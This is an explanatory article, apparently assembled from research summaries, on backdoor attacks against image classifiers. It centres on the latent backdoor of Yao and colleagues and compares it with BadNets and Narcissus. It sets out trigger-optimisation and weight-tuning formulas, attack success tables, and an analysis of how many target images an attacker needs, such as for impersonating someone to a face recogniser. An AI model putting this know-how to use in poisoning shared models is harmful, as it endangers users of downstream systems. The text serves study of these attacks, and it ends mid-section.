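# How many target images a backdoor attack on an image classifier needs, and whether model size changes the answer

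## What is a backdoor, and what does the attacker need to know about its target?

A backdoor in an image classifier is hidden behaviour that appears only when an image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On images without the trigger, the classifier works normally. When the trigger is present, the classifier assigns the image to a class the attacker chose in advance, called the target class, more or less regardless of what else the image shows. A trigger can be a single bright pixel in a corner or a yellow sticky note on a road sign.

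Research on these attacks took off in 2017, according to Gao, Doan and colleagues' survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), and much of the early work gave the attacker broad access to the victim's training data or training process. How much the attacker must know about the target class is a separate question. Someone who wants a face recognition system to mistake strangers for a particular employee might have fifty photographs of that employee, or only one. Yao, Li and colleagues concluded in *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) that a single photograph is enough for a highly effective attack on a large model.

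### Layers, features and classes

A neural network classifier is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, multiplies them by weights, adds constants called biases, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. As Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write it, layer i computes

a_i = φ(w_i · a_{i−1} + b_i)

where a_0 is the image itself as a list of pixel values, w_i and b_i are the layer's weights and biases, and φ is the nonlinear function. The weights and biases are the model's parameters. Training adjusts them until the network's outputs agree, as nearly as possible, with the labels on a large set of example images.

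A feature vector is the list of numbers that an inner layer produces for an image. In networks built for images, the early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into more complex shapes. In a well-trained face recogniser, two photographs of the same person can differ in nearly every pixel and still have similar feature vectors at the last inner layer. The final layer turns the last feature vector into one probability per class, and the model predicts the class with the highest probability.

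The network has a long part that converts the image into features and a short part that uses them to assign a label. A backdoor can depend on either part, and which one it depends on matters greatly when someone reuses the model.

### Planting a backdoor with false labels

The attack in *BadNets* is the standard historical example. Gu and his co-authors considered a user who pays an outside firm to train a model or downloads one that a stranger has trained. Their simplest experiment used an ordinary four-layer network that classified small grey images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with 99.5% accuracy.

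The researchers copied randomly chosen training images, lit one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, and changed the copies' labels. That pixel is always dark in the originals. A 1 with the lit pixel, for instance, was labelled "5". They then retrained the network on the originals and the copies together. Only the pixel distinguishes a 1 labelled "5" from a 1 labelled "1" in this training set, so a network that fits the labels has to use it.

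Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. In the least successful case, the network failed to give the false label on only 0.09% of stamped images. Across all pairings, the error rate on unstamped images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some cases it fell slightly. A user who tests the model on clean images therefore has no reason to suspect a backdoor.

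Those results correspond to the two measures that nearly every later paper reports. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model classifies correctly. An attacker wants a success rate near 100% and a clean accuracy close to that of a model without a backdoor.

The attack also worked on road signs, with a larger network and less tidy images. The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower. The backdoored detectors classified more than 90% of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs, while their average accuracy on clean signs stayed within three percentage points of that of a detector without the backdoor. The researchers also put a real sticky note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the backdoored detector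 classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Gao and colleagues distinguish backdoor attacks from two related attacks. To create an adversarial example, an attacker computes a small change to one particular image that fools an unaltered model. A backdoor attacker alters the model beforehand so that the same trigger works on many images. Conventional data poisoning also corrupts a model through its training data, but the attacker aims to make the model worse in general, which the user will notice.

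An attacker using the *BadNets* method needs to know almost nothing about what the target class looks like. The false label "5" links the trigger pixel to the class, so the attacker can design the trigger without any picture of a 5. The attacker does need control over training images and their labels, and a target class that the model already has.

### Why reusing a model breaks an ordinary backdoor

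Many users have neither the data nor the computing power to train a large network from scratch. VGG-Face, the face recognition model Yao et al. used in their experiments, had already been trained on 2.6 million photographs. Users without these resources usually turn to transfer learning, in which they take a pre-trained model, the teacher, and build from it a student model for a new task. If the teacher has N layers, the user copies the first N − 1, adds a new final layer with one output for each class in the new task, and trains the result on a small set of local images.

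During that training, the user often freezes the first K layers, which means leaving them unchanged. Their feature vectors already describe images well, so changing them brings little benefit and some risk when the dataset is small. Yao and colleagues cite tutorials from Google and Facebook that recommended training only the last layer, which means K = N − 1.

Replacing the final layer weakens an ordinary backdoor, because the false labels taught the network to connect the trigger with one of that layer's outputs. Gu and his co-authors tested how much of a backdoor survives. They adapted a backdoored detector for three classes of American road signs to detect five classes of Swedish signs. They kept the convolutional layers (which scan the image with small filters) and retrained all the later layers from scratch on clean Swedish images.

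Some neurons in the last convolutional layer that had fired only when the trigger was present still did so in the Swedish model. Its accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on triggered ones. In a Swedish model built from a teacher without a backdoor, the trigger lowered accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%. Amplifying the inputs to those neurons in the backdoored model widened the gap. At twenty times the original strength, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered signs, but it also fell to 68.3% on clean ones.

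But the attacker could not choose which errors this attack caused. The trigger still disturbed the feature vector, but nothing in the new final layer linked that disturbance to a class the attacker had chosen. Any misread sign may matter to a driver, but an error the attacker can't control is of very little use to one who wants to pass as a particular employee. Gao and his co-authors make the same point about another early attack on pre-trained models, in which an attacker who doesn't know the new task's labels cannot make the model assign triggered images to a chosen label.

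The attacker also faces a more basic obstacle when the target class is a person the teacher was never trained to recognise. The teacher has no label for that person, so the attacker has no target label to assign to the stamped images. Yao et al.'s latent backdoor avoids this problem by tying the trigger to the target class's feature vectors in a frozen layer. The attacker needs pictures of the target to obtain those vectors.

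### Target images and poisoned samples

Papers on backdoors count two kinds of images, which are easy to confuse. A target image is a clean example of the target class that the attacker holds, and the number of target images measures how much the attacker knows about the class. A poisoned sample is a corrupted example that the attacker has placed in a model's training data, and the number of poisoned samples measures how much access the attacker has to that data.

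The digit experiment in *BadNets* needed no target images to make its trigger, but it used many poisoned samples. Gu and his co-authors report that the attack worked when stamped images made up only 10% of the training set, which is several thousand images for MNIST.

*NARCISSUS* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) considers a victim who assembles a training set from many contributors, such as a company collecting face photographs from its users. Each contributor controls only their own pictures. A contributor who attaches false labels also risks discovery, because anyone who looks through the data can see that the label doesn't match the picture. The attacker therefore works only with images from the target class and leaves every label unchanged.

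If the attacker stamps an arbitrary pattern on a correctly labelled image of a bird, the network can learn the label from the bird and ignore the pattern. Zeng and his co-authors avoid this by using a stand-in model to search for one faint overlay that increases the model's confidence in the target class on all the target images. The overlay acts as a concentrated feature of the class, so a network trained on a few images that carry it learns to rely on it heavily. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds a stronger version of the overlay to an image of something else.

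This attack needs none of the victim's data except examples of the target class. The attacker also trains the stand-in model on public images of unrelated classes, which are easy to get.

On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, the attackers had access to the 5,000 images in the target class, bird. They corrupted 25 of these, which is 0.5% of the class and 0.05% of the training set. The attack success rate was 97.36%, and clean accuracy was 95.20%, compared with 95.59% for a model trained on untouched data. The attackers therefore had 200 times as many target images available as they poisoned.

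Zeng and colleagues also ran the *BadNets* method with the same small numbers of poisoned samples. They ran it once with false labels and once with images of the target class that were stamped but kept their true label. The success rates were as follows.

| Training set | Poisoned samples | Narcissus | BadNets, false labels | BadNets, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 25 of 50,000 | 97.36% | 88.12% | 2.60% |
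| PubFig (faces of public figures) | 3 of 12,454 | 99.89% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 50 of 100,000 | 85.81% | 0.39% | 0.23% |

The older method depends heavily on the false label: in the CIFAR-10 row, correcting the label reduces 88% to less than 3%. The row also shows that the 10% in the digit experiment was not a minimum. I would not infer a general threshold from any of these figures, though, because the same method at the same 0.05% had almost no success on Tiny-ImageNet.

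In the latent backdoor attack, the attacker does not alter the student's training data, so it contains no poisoned samples. The attacker uses stamped images only to retrain the teacher. Yao and colleagues call the attack single-image when the attacker has one target image and multi-image when the attacker has more than one. Their "single image" counts target images, so it is not comparable with the three poisoned faces in the table.

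### Capacity and parameter count

The explanation for the claim about large models depends on capacity, meaning how wide a range of functions a model can fit. Capacity is hard to measure directly, so people tend to use the number of parameters as the measure of size.

A network's parameter count depends heavily on how it uses those parameters. *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026) gives an example. A fully connected layer with 512 units that takes in a small colour image of 3,072 numbers has (3,072 + 1) × 512 parameters, or about 1.57 million. A convolutional layer with 64 filters, each three pixels by three across three colour channels, has only (9 × 3 + 1) × 64 = 1,792, because it applies the same filters at every position in the image. Having nearly 900 times as many parameters doesn't mean the first layer is 900 times as useful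 for classifying images.

Parameter count is only a proxy for capacity, and sometimes a poor one. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) cites an extreme case from statistical theory, the family of sine curves whose only parameter is frequency. For any number of suitably placed points, and any way of dividing them into two groups, some curve in the family separates the groups.

In *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) measured something closer to practical capacity by training networks on larger and larger sets of images until the networks could no longer fit every label. Convolutional networks fitted more images per parameter than fully connected networks or vision transformers (a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches), even when the labels were random. The training algorithm also affected how many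 images a network could fit. Within a single design, the number of randomly labelled images a network could fit grew roughly in proportion to its number of parameters. It is therefore much safer to compare capacity between two widths of the same network than between two different designs.

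## How can a backdoor be planted for a class the model does not yet have?

The latent backdoor of Yao and colleagues ties its trigger to feature vectors instead of a label, so it can stay inactive in a teacher model that lacks the target class. It becomes active when a user trains a student model from the teacher and includes that class.

*Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, a set of conference slides by Yao, Li and colleagues, gives the example of a doctoral student who wants an adviser's access rights to approve a thesis. The department plans to build a face recognition system from a public teacher model, so the student plants a backdoor for the adviser's face in that model. Once the department has trained its own model on photographs of the faculty, anyone who presents the trigger can pass as the adviser.

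The attacker must control the teacher at some point before the user downloads it, but doesn't need access to the user's training data or training process. The attacker also needs target images, which show the adviser, and non-target images, which show other things of the same kind, in this case other people's faces.

### Choosing the trigger and tuning the weights

The attacker first replaces the teacher's final layer with a temporary one that has an output for the target and one for each non-target class, then retrains the model on pictures of the target and the non-target classes. This step matters most when the teacher's task is very different from the student's. In one of Yao and colleagues' experiments, the teacher recognised faces and the student identified people by their irises, so the researchers retrained the teacher on iris pictures.

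The attacker also picks a planting layer, the inner layer where triggered images should come to resemble the target. Let F(x) be this layer's feature vector for an image x, T the set of target images and O the set of non-target images.

The trigger's position and shape are fixed in advance. In all of Yao and colleagues' experiments it was a square in the bottom right corner that covered 4% of the image, which leaves only its colours to choose. Stamping a pattern Δ on an image x gives

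A(x, Δ) = (1 − m) ∘ x + m ∘ Δ

where m is a mask that equals 1 inside the square and 0 elsewhere, and ∘ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Inside the square the pixels come from Δ, and outside it they come from the original image. The attacker then looks for the pattern

Δ* = argmin_Δ Σ_{x ∈ T ∪ O} Σ_{t ∈ T} D(F(A(x, Δ)), F(t))

Here "argmin" means the choice of Δ that makes the sum as small as possible, and D measures how far apart two feature vectors are. For D, Yao and colleagues used the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between corresponding entries. The formula selects the pattern that, when stamped on any picture, brings the picture's feature vector as close as possible to those of the target images. The model's weights do not change at this stage.

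A small square can only shift a feature vector so far, so the attacker goes on to alter the weights as well. That requires a fixed vector to aim at, which the attacker records from the target images:

r = argmin_v Σ_{t ∈ T} D(v, F(t))

This is the single vector with the smallest total distance to the target images' feature vectors. The attacker then tunes the weights to reduce a two-part loss, computed for each image x with true label y:

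J = ℓ(y, M(x)) + λ · D(F(A(x, Δ*)), r)

M(x) is the model's prediction for the clean image. The term ℓ is the ordinary training loss, which is large when that prediction is wrong, so it keeps the model accurate on clean images. The other term is large when the stamped copy's feature vector is far from r. The number λ sets the backdoor's weight relative to clean accuracy.

Unlike *BadNets*, this procedure never gives a stamped picture a false label. The term containing the trigger includes no label, so the attacker can later delete the target's label without deleting the backdoor.

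### The recorded vector is an average

With squared error, r has a simple form. Suppose there are n target images with feature vectors f₁, …, fₙ. Apart from a constant factor, the attacker is minimising

S(v) = |v − f₁|² + … + |v − fₙ|²

The derivative of S with respect to v is 2[(v − f₁) + … + (v − fₙ)]. It equals zero only when v = (f₁ + … + fₙ)/n, so the recorded vector is the mean of the target images' feature vectors. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), an independent re-implementation of eight backdoor attacks, also describes this vector as the target class's average representation.

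For example, three target images might have the two-entry feature vectors (2, 0), (4, 2) and (3, 4). Their mean is (3, 2), where S is 10. An attacker who had only the first image would record (2, 0) instead, where S over all three images is 25.

The trigger formula has the same goal. For any vector v,

S(v) = n · |v − f̄|² + S(f̄)

where f̄ is the mean, and S(f̄) does not depend on v. Making a stamped image's feature vector close to all the target images at once is therefore the same as making it close to their mean.

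The number of target images matters because it determines how well this mean represents the class. If the images are a random sample of the class, the expected squared distance between their mean and the true class average is σ²/n, where σ² is the expected squared distance for one image, so using 45 images instead of one divides it by 45. Averaging many photographs largely cancels out the lighting and pose particular to each. Yao and colleagues' success rates did fall on all four of their tasks when they used one target image.

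The σ²/n formula doesn't directly give a success rate, though. The attacker needs the student to assign r to the target class, and the student may do so even if r is some distance from the class average.

### Restoring the teacher, and what the user then does

After tuning the weights, the attacker replaces the temporary final layer with the original one, which no longer exactly fits the altered layers beneath it. *Practical Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning Systems* (Yao, 2020), the doctoral thesis that grew out of this work, adds that the attacker can retune the final layer on the original training data to recover the teacher's accuracy. The released model has the same list of classes as before. The attacker recommends that users freeze at least the layers up to the planting layer, much like the usual advice for a clean teacher.

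The department unknowingly completes the backdoor when it adds a new final layer and trains that layer on correctly labelled photographs of its staff, including the adviser. The new layer learns to assign the adviser's label to feature vectors like the adviser's, which stamped images already have.

The wording of the student model's label doesn't matter, because the attacker never used it. In Yao's example, a backdoor aimed at Elon Musk works whether the label is "Musk" or "Tesla Founder", as long as the pictures show the same person.

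### Why the backdoor should survive

The argument that the backdoor survives treats the student as two functions in sequence. The frozen layers compute a feature vector F(x), and the layers above compute the predicted class G(F(x)). If a stamped image and a real target image had exactly the same feature vector, any G would give them the same label, so the attacker doesn't need to know how the user trains the upper layers.

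In practice the two vectors are similar but not identical, and Yao and colleagues argue that the similarity extends to the final classification. They conclude that a student model with high accuracy will assign triggered inputs to the target class with the same probability.

That conclusion depends on several conditions. The user must leave every layer up to the planting layer frozen, since training those layers can remove the backdoor. The student must include the target class and have learned to recognise it. The user's own pictures of the target must also produce feature vectors like those of the attacker's pictures. *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence that this last condition can hold. In its plot of ResNet-18 feature vectors, reduced to fewer dimensions, dog pictures from the internet fell in the same region as the dogs in CIFAR-10.

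The phrase "with the same probability" is only approximate. In the multi-image attack on traffic signs, the student classified 85.6% of clean signs correctly but assigned 100% of triggered inputs to the target class. The rates can differ because clean accuracy is an average over all classes and includes difficult images, while every triggered input is pushed towards one vector that is fairly typical of the target class.

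Similarity between vectors isn't enough either, because two similar vectors can lie on opposite sides of the boundary between two classes. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) more carefully describes a trigger as moving images into a backdoor region, a set of feature vectors that the upper layers assign to the target label. An image's feature vector then doesn't have to match a target image's exactly, and other changes to the image could move it into the same region. In a latent backdoor, the upper layers don't exist yet when the attacker chooses r, so the attacker uses the target images to estimate where the region will be.

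When the student has only one layer above the planting layer, the mean of the target images' feature vectors is a safe estimate. That layer gives each class a score of the form w · z + b for a feature vector z, so the target's lead over any other class has the same form. The lead at the mean is therefore the average of the leads at the individual vectors. If the student classifies all of the attacker's target images correctly, those leads are all positive, so the student also assigns the mean to the target class.

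The guarantee covers Yao and colleagues' digit and iris experiments, where the user trained only the final layer. It does not extend to their traffic-sign and face students, which had two trainable layers above the planting layer. With one target image, the guarantee holds for any upper layers, because r is that image's own feature vector and the student therefore gives both the same label. For the backdoor to work, triggered inputs must still have feature vectors close enough to r, which is not guaranteed.

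Pang and colleagues tested how much the choice of upper layers matters. They planted latent backdoors in CIFAR-10 models and attached several types of classifier to the inner layers: one or two fully connected layers, a Bayes classifier, a support vector machine and a random forest. The attack succeeded on at least 99.8% of triggered inputs with every classifier. Pang and colleagues suggest that classifiers used as upper layers tend to be simple and almost linear, so a shift in feature space affects them all in much the same way.

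This is good evidence that the backdoor does not depend on a particular final layer, but it's an easier test than adding a new class. The teacher and the downstream classifier used the same dataset, so the teacher had already been trained on the target class. Even the *BadNets* attack had a success rate of 64.7% to 73.5% after the classifier was changed, compared with 72.4% before. Pang and colleagues' default settings also list 1,000 samples per class for the latent backdoor, far more than the attacker had for the target class in Yao and colleagues' work.

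When Pang and colleagues moved the backdoored models from ten ImageNet classes to CIFAR-10, the latent backdoor's success rate was 10.0%, no better than chance with ten classes. *BadNets* reached 77.0% in the same test. They attribute this to the stronger attacks fitting the trigger and the model too closely to the original training data. The survival argument doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that both stamped images from the new task and the new task's pictures of the target still land near r.

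### How much the attacker has to prepare

Yao and colleagues tested whether an attacker using the multi-image attack could skip the search for a trigger pattern. On traffic signs, the optimised trigger had a 100% success rate. The 100 randomly generated patterns they tried all had success rates below 20%, and the student's clean accuracy became unpredictable. Plain white, yellow and blue squares stayed below 5.5%.

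*BadNets* could use a plain yellow square because it also gave the stamped training images a false label. Without false labels, the weight tuning has to move the stamped images' feature vectors to r by itself. Yao and colleagues think the optimised pattern gives the tuning a starting point from which it can converge.

Another set of experiments varied the layer where the backdoor was planted. An attacker would prefer an early layer, since users are less likely to retrain it. However, the earliest layer that worked well was always close to the end of the network: the third of four for digits, the sixth of eight for traffic signs, and the fourteenth of sixteen for faces and irises. Planting the backdoor any earlier greatly reduced its success.

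Yao and colleagues attribute this to the length of the feature vectors in the early convolutional layers, which they put at about 25,000 entries for VGG-Face. With vectors that long, the tuning often failed to converge. They leave open whether an attacker with much more data and computing power could make it work, so the limit may be specific to their implementation.

The exact choice of layer mattered little within the last few layers. For faces and irises, the researchers planted the backdoor in layer 14 or 15 and had the user freeze 14 or 15 layers, always including the planting layer. The success rate was 100% in every combination they tested.

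The remaining experiments concerned the non-target images. The "single" in "single-image attack" refers only to the target image. In the main multi-image experiments, the attacker had far more non-target images than target images.

| Task | Target images | Non-target images | Planting layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 45 | 30,000 in 5 classes | 3 of 4 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 39,000 in 43 classes | 6 of 8 |
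| Faces | 45 | 3,000 in 31 classes | 14 of 16 |
| Irises | 3 | 8,000 in 480 classes | 15 of 16 |

Most of these images were unnecessary. On faces, non-target images from only two people gave 83.6% success, and images from eight people gave 100%. On irises, images from 32 of the 480 people were enough for 100%. Two pictures per person gave 93.1% on faces, and four gave 100%. Yao and colleagues report the minimum number of people and the minimum number of pictures per person separately, so eight people with four pictures each might not be enough. These figures also do not show how few non-target images an attacker with only one target image would need.

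Such images are often easy to get. The attacker reused the teacher's training data for digits and traffic signs, and used a public dataset for irises. But the images have to resemble those in the student's task, so the attacker must know roughly what that task will be. Wang and colleagues consider this a real restriction and classify the latent backdoor as an attack that needs prior knowledge of the user's task.

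*BadEncoder* (2021), a paper on backdoors in pre-trained image encoders, compared its own attack with the latent backdoor. It gave both attacks the same single target image, then varied the share of non-target images from the user's task that the latent backdoor could use.

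## How much success is lost with one target image instead of several, and why?

In Yao and colleagues' experiments, attack success fell by 8 to 50 percentage points when the attacker had one picture of the target instead of several. The researchers ran the multi-image attack on their four tasks, then repeated it with a single target image and left the rest of the set-up unchanged. Their single-image figures are means over 20 runs per task, except for irises, where they did 16 runs because the dataset has only 16 pictures of each person. They do not say how many runs produced the multi-image figures.

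| Task | Images in multi-image attack | Success, several images | Success, one image | Clean accuracy, several images | Clean accuracy, one image | Clean accuracy, no backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 45 | 96.6% | 46.6% | 97.3% | 97.5% | 96.0% |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 100.0% | 70.1% | 85.6% | 83.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces | 45 | 100.0% | 92.4% | 91.8% | 90.2% | 97.4% |
| Irises | 3 | 100.0% | 78.6% | 90.8% | 91.1% | 90.4% |

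Success fell by 50.0 points on digits, 29.9 on traffic signs, 21.4 on irises and 7.6 on faces. On a conference slide comparing the two success rates, Yao and colleagues comment that the attack "still works pretty well" with one image. That is fair for faces, but on digits most triggered inputs missed the target class.

The iris attack went from three target images to one, while the other three attacks went from 45 or 50 to one. Three iris images already gave 100% success, so a larger set could not have raised the success rate. An attacker may therefore need very few extra images to recover most of the lost success. For the other three tasks, Yao and colleagues published no results between one image and 45 or 50, and five or ten might have worked as well as the full set.

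The researchers measured success by putting the trigger on images of things the student had no class for. For example, the digit student had classes only for the digits 5 to 9, and they tested it on 5,000 stamped pictures of the digits 0 to 4. A student has to give such an image one of its own labels even without a trigger. If the digit student spread these images evenly over its five classes, a fifth would land in the target class by default, so 46.6% is a weaker result than it looks. This default rate would be about 6% for the 17 traffic signs, under 2% for the 65 faces and 0.2% for the 520 irises.

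Using one target image instead of several lowered attack success but barely changed clean accuracy, which rose by 0.2 points on digits and 0.3 on irises and fell by 2.0 on traffic signs and 1.6 on faces. Only the face students were clearly less accurate than a student built from a clean teacher, by 5.6 points with 45 target images and 7.2 with one.

Yao and colleagues predicted that attack success would match clean accuracy. With one target image, this roughly held for faces, but success was 12 to 14 points below clean accuracy on irises and traffic signs, and 51 points below on digits. The digit student classified 97.5% of clean images correctly, so the shortfall must come from where the trigger moved the images, not from poor recognition of the target class.

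### Target photographs from other sources

In all these experiments, the attacker's target images came from the same dataset as the user's training images. In practice, an attacker would more likely photograph the target or search for pictures online, and Yao and colleagues tried this in three more tests.

For the first test, they photographed stop signs on an American street with smartphones, then attacked a student model trained on LISA, the American sign dataset from the earlier experiment. For the second, they cropped irises out of headshots from a Google search. Eight volunteers supplied the user's training set, 160 phone pictures of their own irises. The third test simulated an attacker who wants to impersonate a future president and plants backdoors for likely candidates before the election. The attacker used low-resolution headshots from the web, while the student was trained on 1,700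 frames of high-resolution video showing 13 members of Congress.

| Target | Images in multi-image attack | Success, several images | Success, one image | Clean accuracy, several images | Clean accuracy, one image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 10 or 16 | 100% | 67.1% | 88.8% | 87.4% |
| Iris | 5 | 90.8% | 77.1% | 96.2% | 97.7% |
| Politician | 10 | 99.8% | 90.0% | 97.1% | 96.7% |

The number of stop-sign photographs is uncertain. Yao and colleagues describe taking 10 pictures, then give the result for "all 16 images". Yao's 2020 thesis repeats both numbers, as does *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Networks in the Wild*, a thesis by coauthor Li (2023) that includes the same experiments. All three report the same success rates, so the discrepancy affects only how many images the attack needed to reach 100%.

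For an attacker with one image, the change of source made little difference. Success fell from 70.1% to 67.1% on traffic signs, from 78.6% to 77.1% on irises, and from 92.4% to 90.0% on faces. The comparison is loose because the new iris student had 8 classes instead of 520 and the new face student had 13 instead of 65. With fewer classes, a stamped image is probably more likely to be assigned to the target class, which would offset some of the harm from using unfamiliar photographs.

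The politician test also shows that more target images in total don't help if they show different targets. Yao and colleagues collected 10 pictures of each of nine politicians and planted backdoors for several of them in one teacher model. Success stayed close to 100% with up to three targets, then declined to 60% with all nine. The researchers attribute the decline to the additional triggers, each of which makes it harder for the weight tuning to converge.

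### One image as an estimate of a class

Yao and colleagues expected the single-image attack to do worse, because it is harder to extract the target's features accurately from one picture. The recorded vector isn't averaged over other pictures, so it keeps the effects of a shadow, a tilted head or an odd pen stroke.

Averages like the one in the multi-image attack are central to few-shot learning, in which a model recognises a class from a handful of examples. In *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017), the prototype of a class is the mean of its examples' feature vectors, and the model assigns a new image to the class with the nearest prototype. In the backdoor attack, the user's student has learned its classes from plenty of images, and the attacker's average is instead the point that the student classifies.

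A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows how the number of images enters. Take two classes whose mean feature vectors lie a distance d apart, and measure each image's position along the line through the two means. Suppose that the positions within each class follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and that the student puts its boundary halfway between the means. The average of n independent target images then has standard deviation s/√n. It falls on the wrong side of the boundary with probability

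Φ(−(d/2) / (s/√n)) = Φ(−√n · d/(2s))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The ratio d/(2s) is the distance from the class mean to the boundary, counted in standard deviations.

| Target images | d/(2s) = 0.5 | d/(2s) = 1 | d/(2s) = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 19% | 4.2% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 5.7% | 0.08% | under 0.001% |
| 45 | 0.04% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

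Using 45 images instead of one helps an attacker a lot when the classes overlap heavily, as in the first column, but very little when they are well separated, because one image already lands on the right side almost 98% of the time. Because n appears under a square root, doubling the separation helps as much as quadrupling the number of images. One image with the features in the last column works better than ten images with those in the first.

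The spread s can be much smaller than a class's total variation, because images of one class differ in many directions and only the variation along the line between two class means can move an average across the boundary between them. Even if a typical image lies as far from its own class mean as the two class means lie from each other, s is only a tenth of d when the variation spreads evenly over 100 independent directions. Then d/(2s) = 5, and a single image falls on the wrong side less than once in a million.

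Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, gave a fuller version of this argument for a classifier that assigns a new image to the nearer of two prototypes. Their error rate is also the tail of a normal distribution. It falls when the class centres are farther apart relative to the spread within each class, when there are more examples, and when that spread covers more directions. It rises when more of the spread lies along the line between the centres.

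One experiment measured how far good features can make up for scarce examples. It used feature vectors from ResNet50, an image classifier trained on 1,000 classes, to tell apart pairs of classes drawn from 1,000 others. Accuracy was 92.0% with one example per class and 98.6% with five. With raw pixels, or with the features of an untrained network, accuracy was only about 50 to 65%, when guessing gives 50%. Training the network raised accuracy far more than the four extra examples did.

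The formula also works on human brain activity. In *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2025) applied it to activity recorded while people looked at photographs, and it accurately predicted the errors of classifiers trained on five examples per class. They also found that accuracy in artificial networks improves across the early and middle layers mainly because each class varies in more directions. The layer in which an attacker plants a backdoor may therefore affect how well one picture represents its class.

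### Why the first few extra images are worth the most

*A Theoretical Analysis of the Number of Shots in Few-Shot Learning* (Cao, Law and Fidler, 2019) derives a lower bound on the accuracy of prototypical networks. The bound depends on the number of examples per class, k, only through the factor 1 + 1/k, which multiplies the variation within classes. This factor is 2 with one example, 1.33 with three and 1.02 with 45, and it approaches 1 as k grows. Going from one example to three therefore achieves two thirds of the largest possible reduction in the factor.

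The 1 in that factor comes from the new image that the classifier has to label. That image's individual variation remains however many examples the prototype has. The attacker avoids this part of the error by aiming every stamped image at the average. In the idealised case, where stamped images land exactly on the average, the attacker's error goes to zero as n grows.

Measured accuracies show the same shrinking gains. Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun (2021), in *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data*, tested several few-shot methods on tasks with five unfamiliar classes. On the benchmark CIFAR-FS, prototypical networks averaged 63.8% accuracy with one example per class, 80.1% with five (a gain of 16.3 points) and 83.0% with ten (a further 2.9 points).

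On FC100, a harder benchmark whose test classes have less in common with the training classes, the averages were 37.2%, 50.5% and 56.2%, so going from five examples to ten still added 5.7 points. This matches the simplified example, which implies that later images should help more when the features separate the classes poorly. Two benchmarks can't establish the rule, but the other methods in the study that retrain only the final layer showed the same difference between the two benchmarks.

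### When stamped images miss the average

The estimation argument explains why success falls, but does not by itself explain a fall of 50 points on digits. With n = 1, the recorded vector lies on the wrong side of the boundary about as often as the student misclassifies an ordinary image of the target class. The digit student misclassified only 2.5% of clean digits, so the recorded vector would be on the wrong side in about one run out of 40, yet 53.4% of the triggered inputs failed.

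The likely missing piece is the distance between the recorded vector and the stamped images. The attacker tunes the weights to bring the two together, but they need not meet. Suppose the stamped images stop a distance g short of the recorded vector, on the side towards the other class. The probability of failure becomes

Φ(−√n · (d/2 − g)/s)

so a shortfall has the same effect as moving the two classes closer together. Take well-separated classes with d/(2s) = 2, where the student misclassifies only 2.3% of ordinary images. If g is 1.5 times s, then (d/2 − g)/s is 0.5, and the failure rates are those in the first column of the table above: 31% with one image and 0.04% with 45.

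An attacker with 45 images records a vector near the middle of the class, so stamped images can land some distance from it and still get the target label. A single image may be correctly classified but lie close to a boundary, where a small miss is enough to make the attack fail. If this explanation is right, using one target image is a problem mainly when the tuning is imprecise. An attacker who could move stamped images exactly onto the recorded vector would fail only about as often as the student misclassifies clean images of the target.

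Even with a shortfall, an example with a single boundary cannot reproduce the digit results. If attacks with one target image failed more than half the time, the stamped images would typically be stopping on the wrong side of the boundary, and averaging more target images would raise the failure rate. But the digit student had four rival classes. An unusual 7 might lie close to the boundary with the 9s or with any of the other three classes, and the combined chance of crossing at least one of the four boundaries can exceed half.

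The number of target images may also matter at other stages of the attack. Before searching for a trigger, the attacker retrains the teacher to recognise the target class, which for digits meant learning it from one picture among 30,000 of other digits. The attacker uses the target images again in the tuning stage. Yao and colleagues did not test these effects separately, and they attribute the especially large drop in success on digits to the digit model's small size.

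### Errors that extra photographs leave in place

Averaging removes only what differs from one picture to the next. If all the attacker's pictures share a feature that the user's pictures lack, such as the blur of low-resolution headshots, their average keeps it. In the example, the average settles at the class mean plus a fixed offset, and adding more pictures from the same source does not reduce that offset.

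The iris tests are consistent with such an offset. Five irises cropped from web photographs gave 90.8% success, while three from the user's own dataset gave 100%. The student models also differed, so the source of the pictures may not fully explain the difference. The ten politician headshots gave 99.8% success, which shows that an unfamiliar source does not always lower success much.

Pictures from the same session can also share accidental features. If the positions of any two of the attacker's pictures along the line have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is s² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) instead of s²/n. With ρ = 0.5, ten pictures reduce the variance only to 0.55 s², while two independent pictures would reduce it to 0.5 s². Ten photographs of one stop sign in the same afternoon light may therefore give an attacker much less information about stop signs than ten independent photographs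 would. This evidently did no harm in Yao and colleagues' test, since the multi-image attack on stop signs succeeded every time.

### Means without a spread

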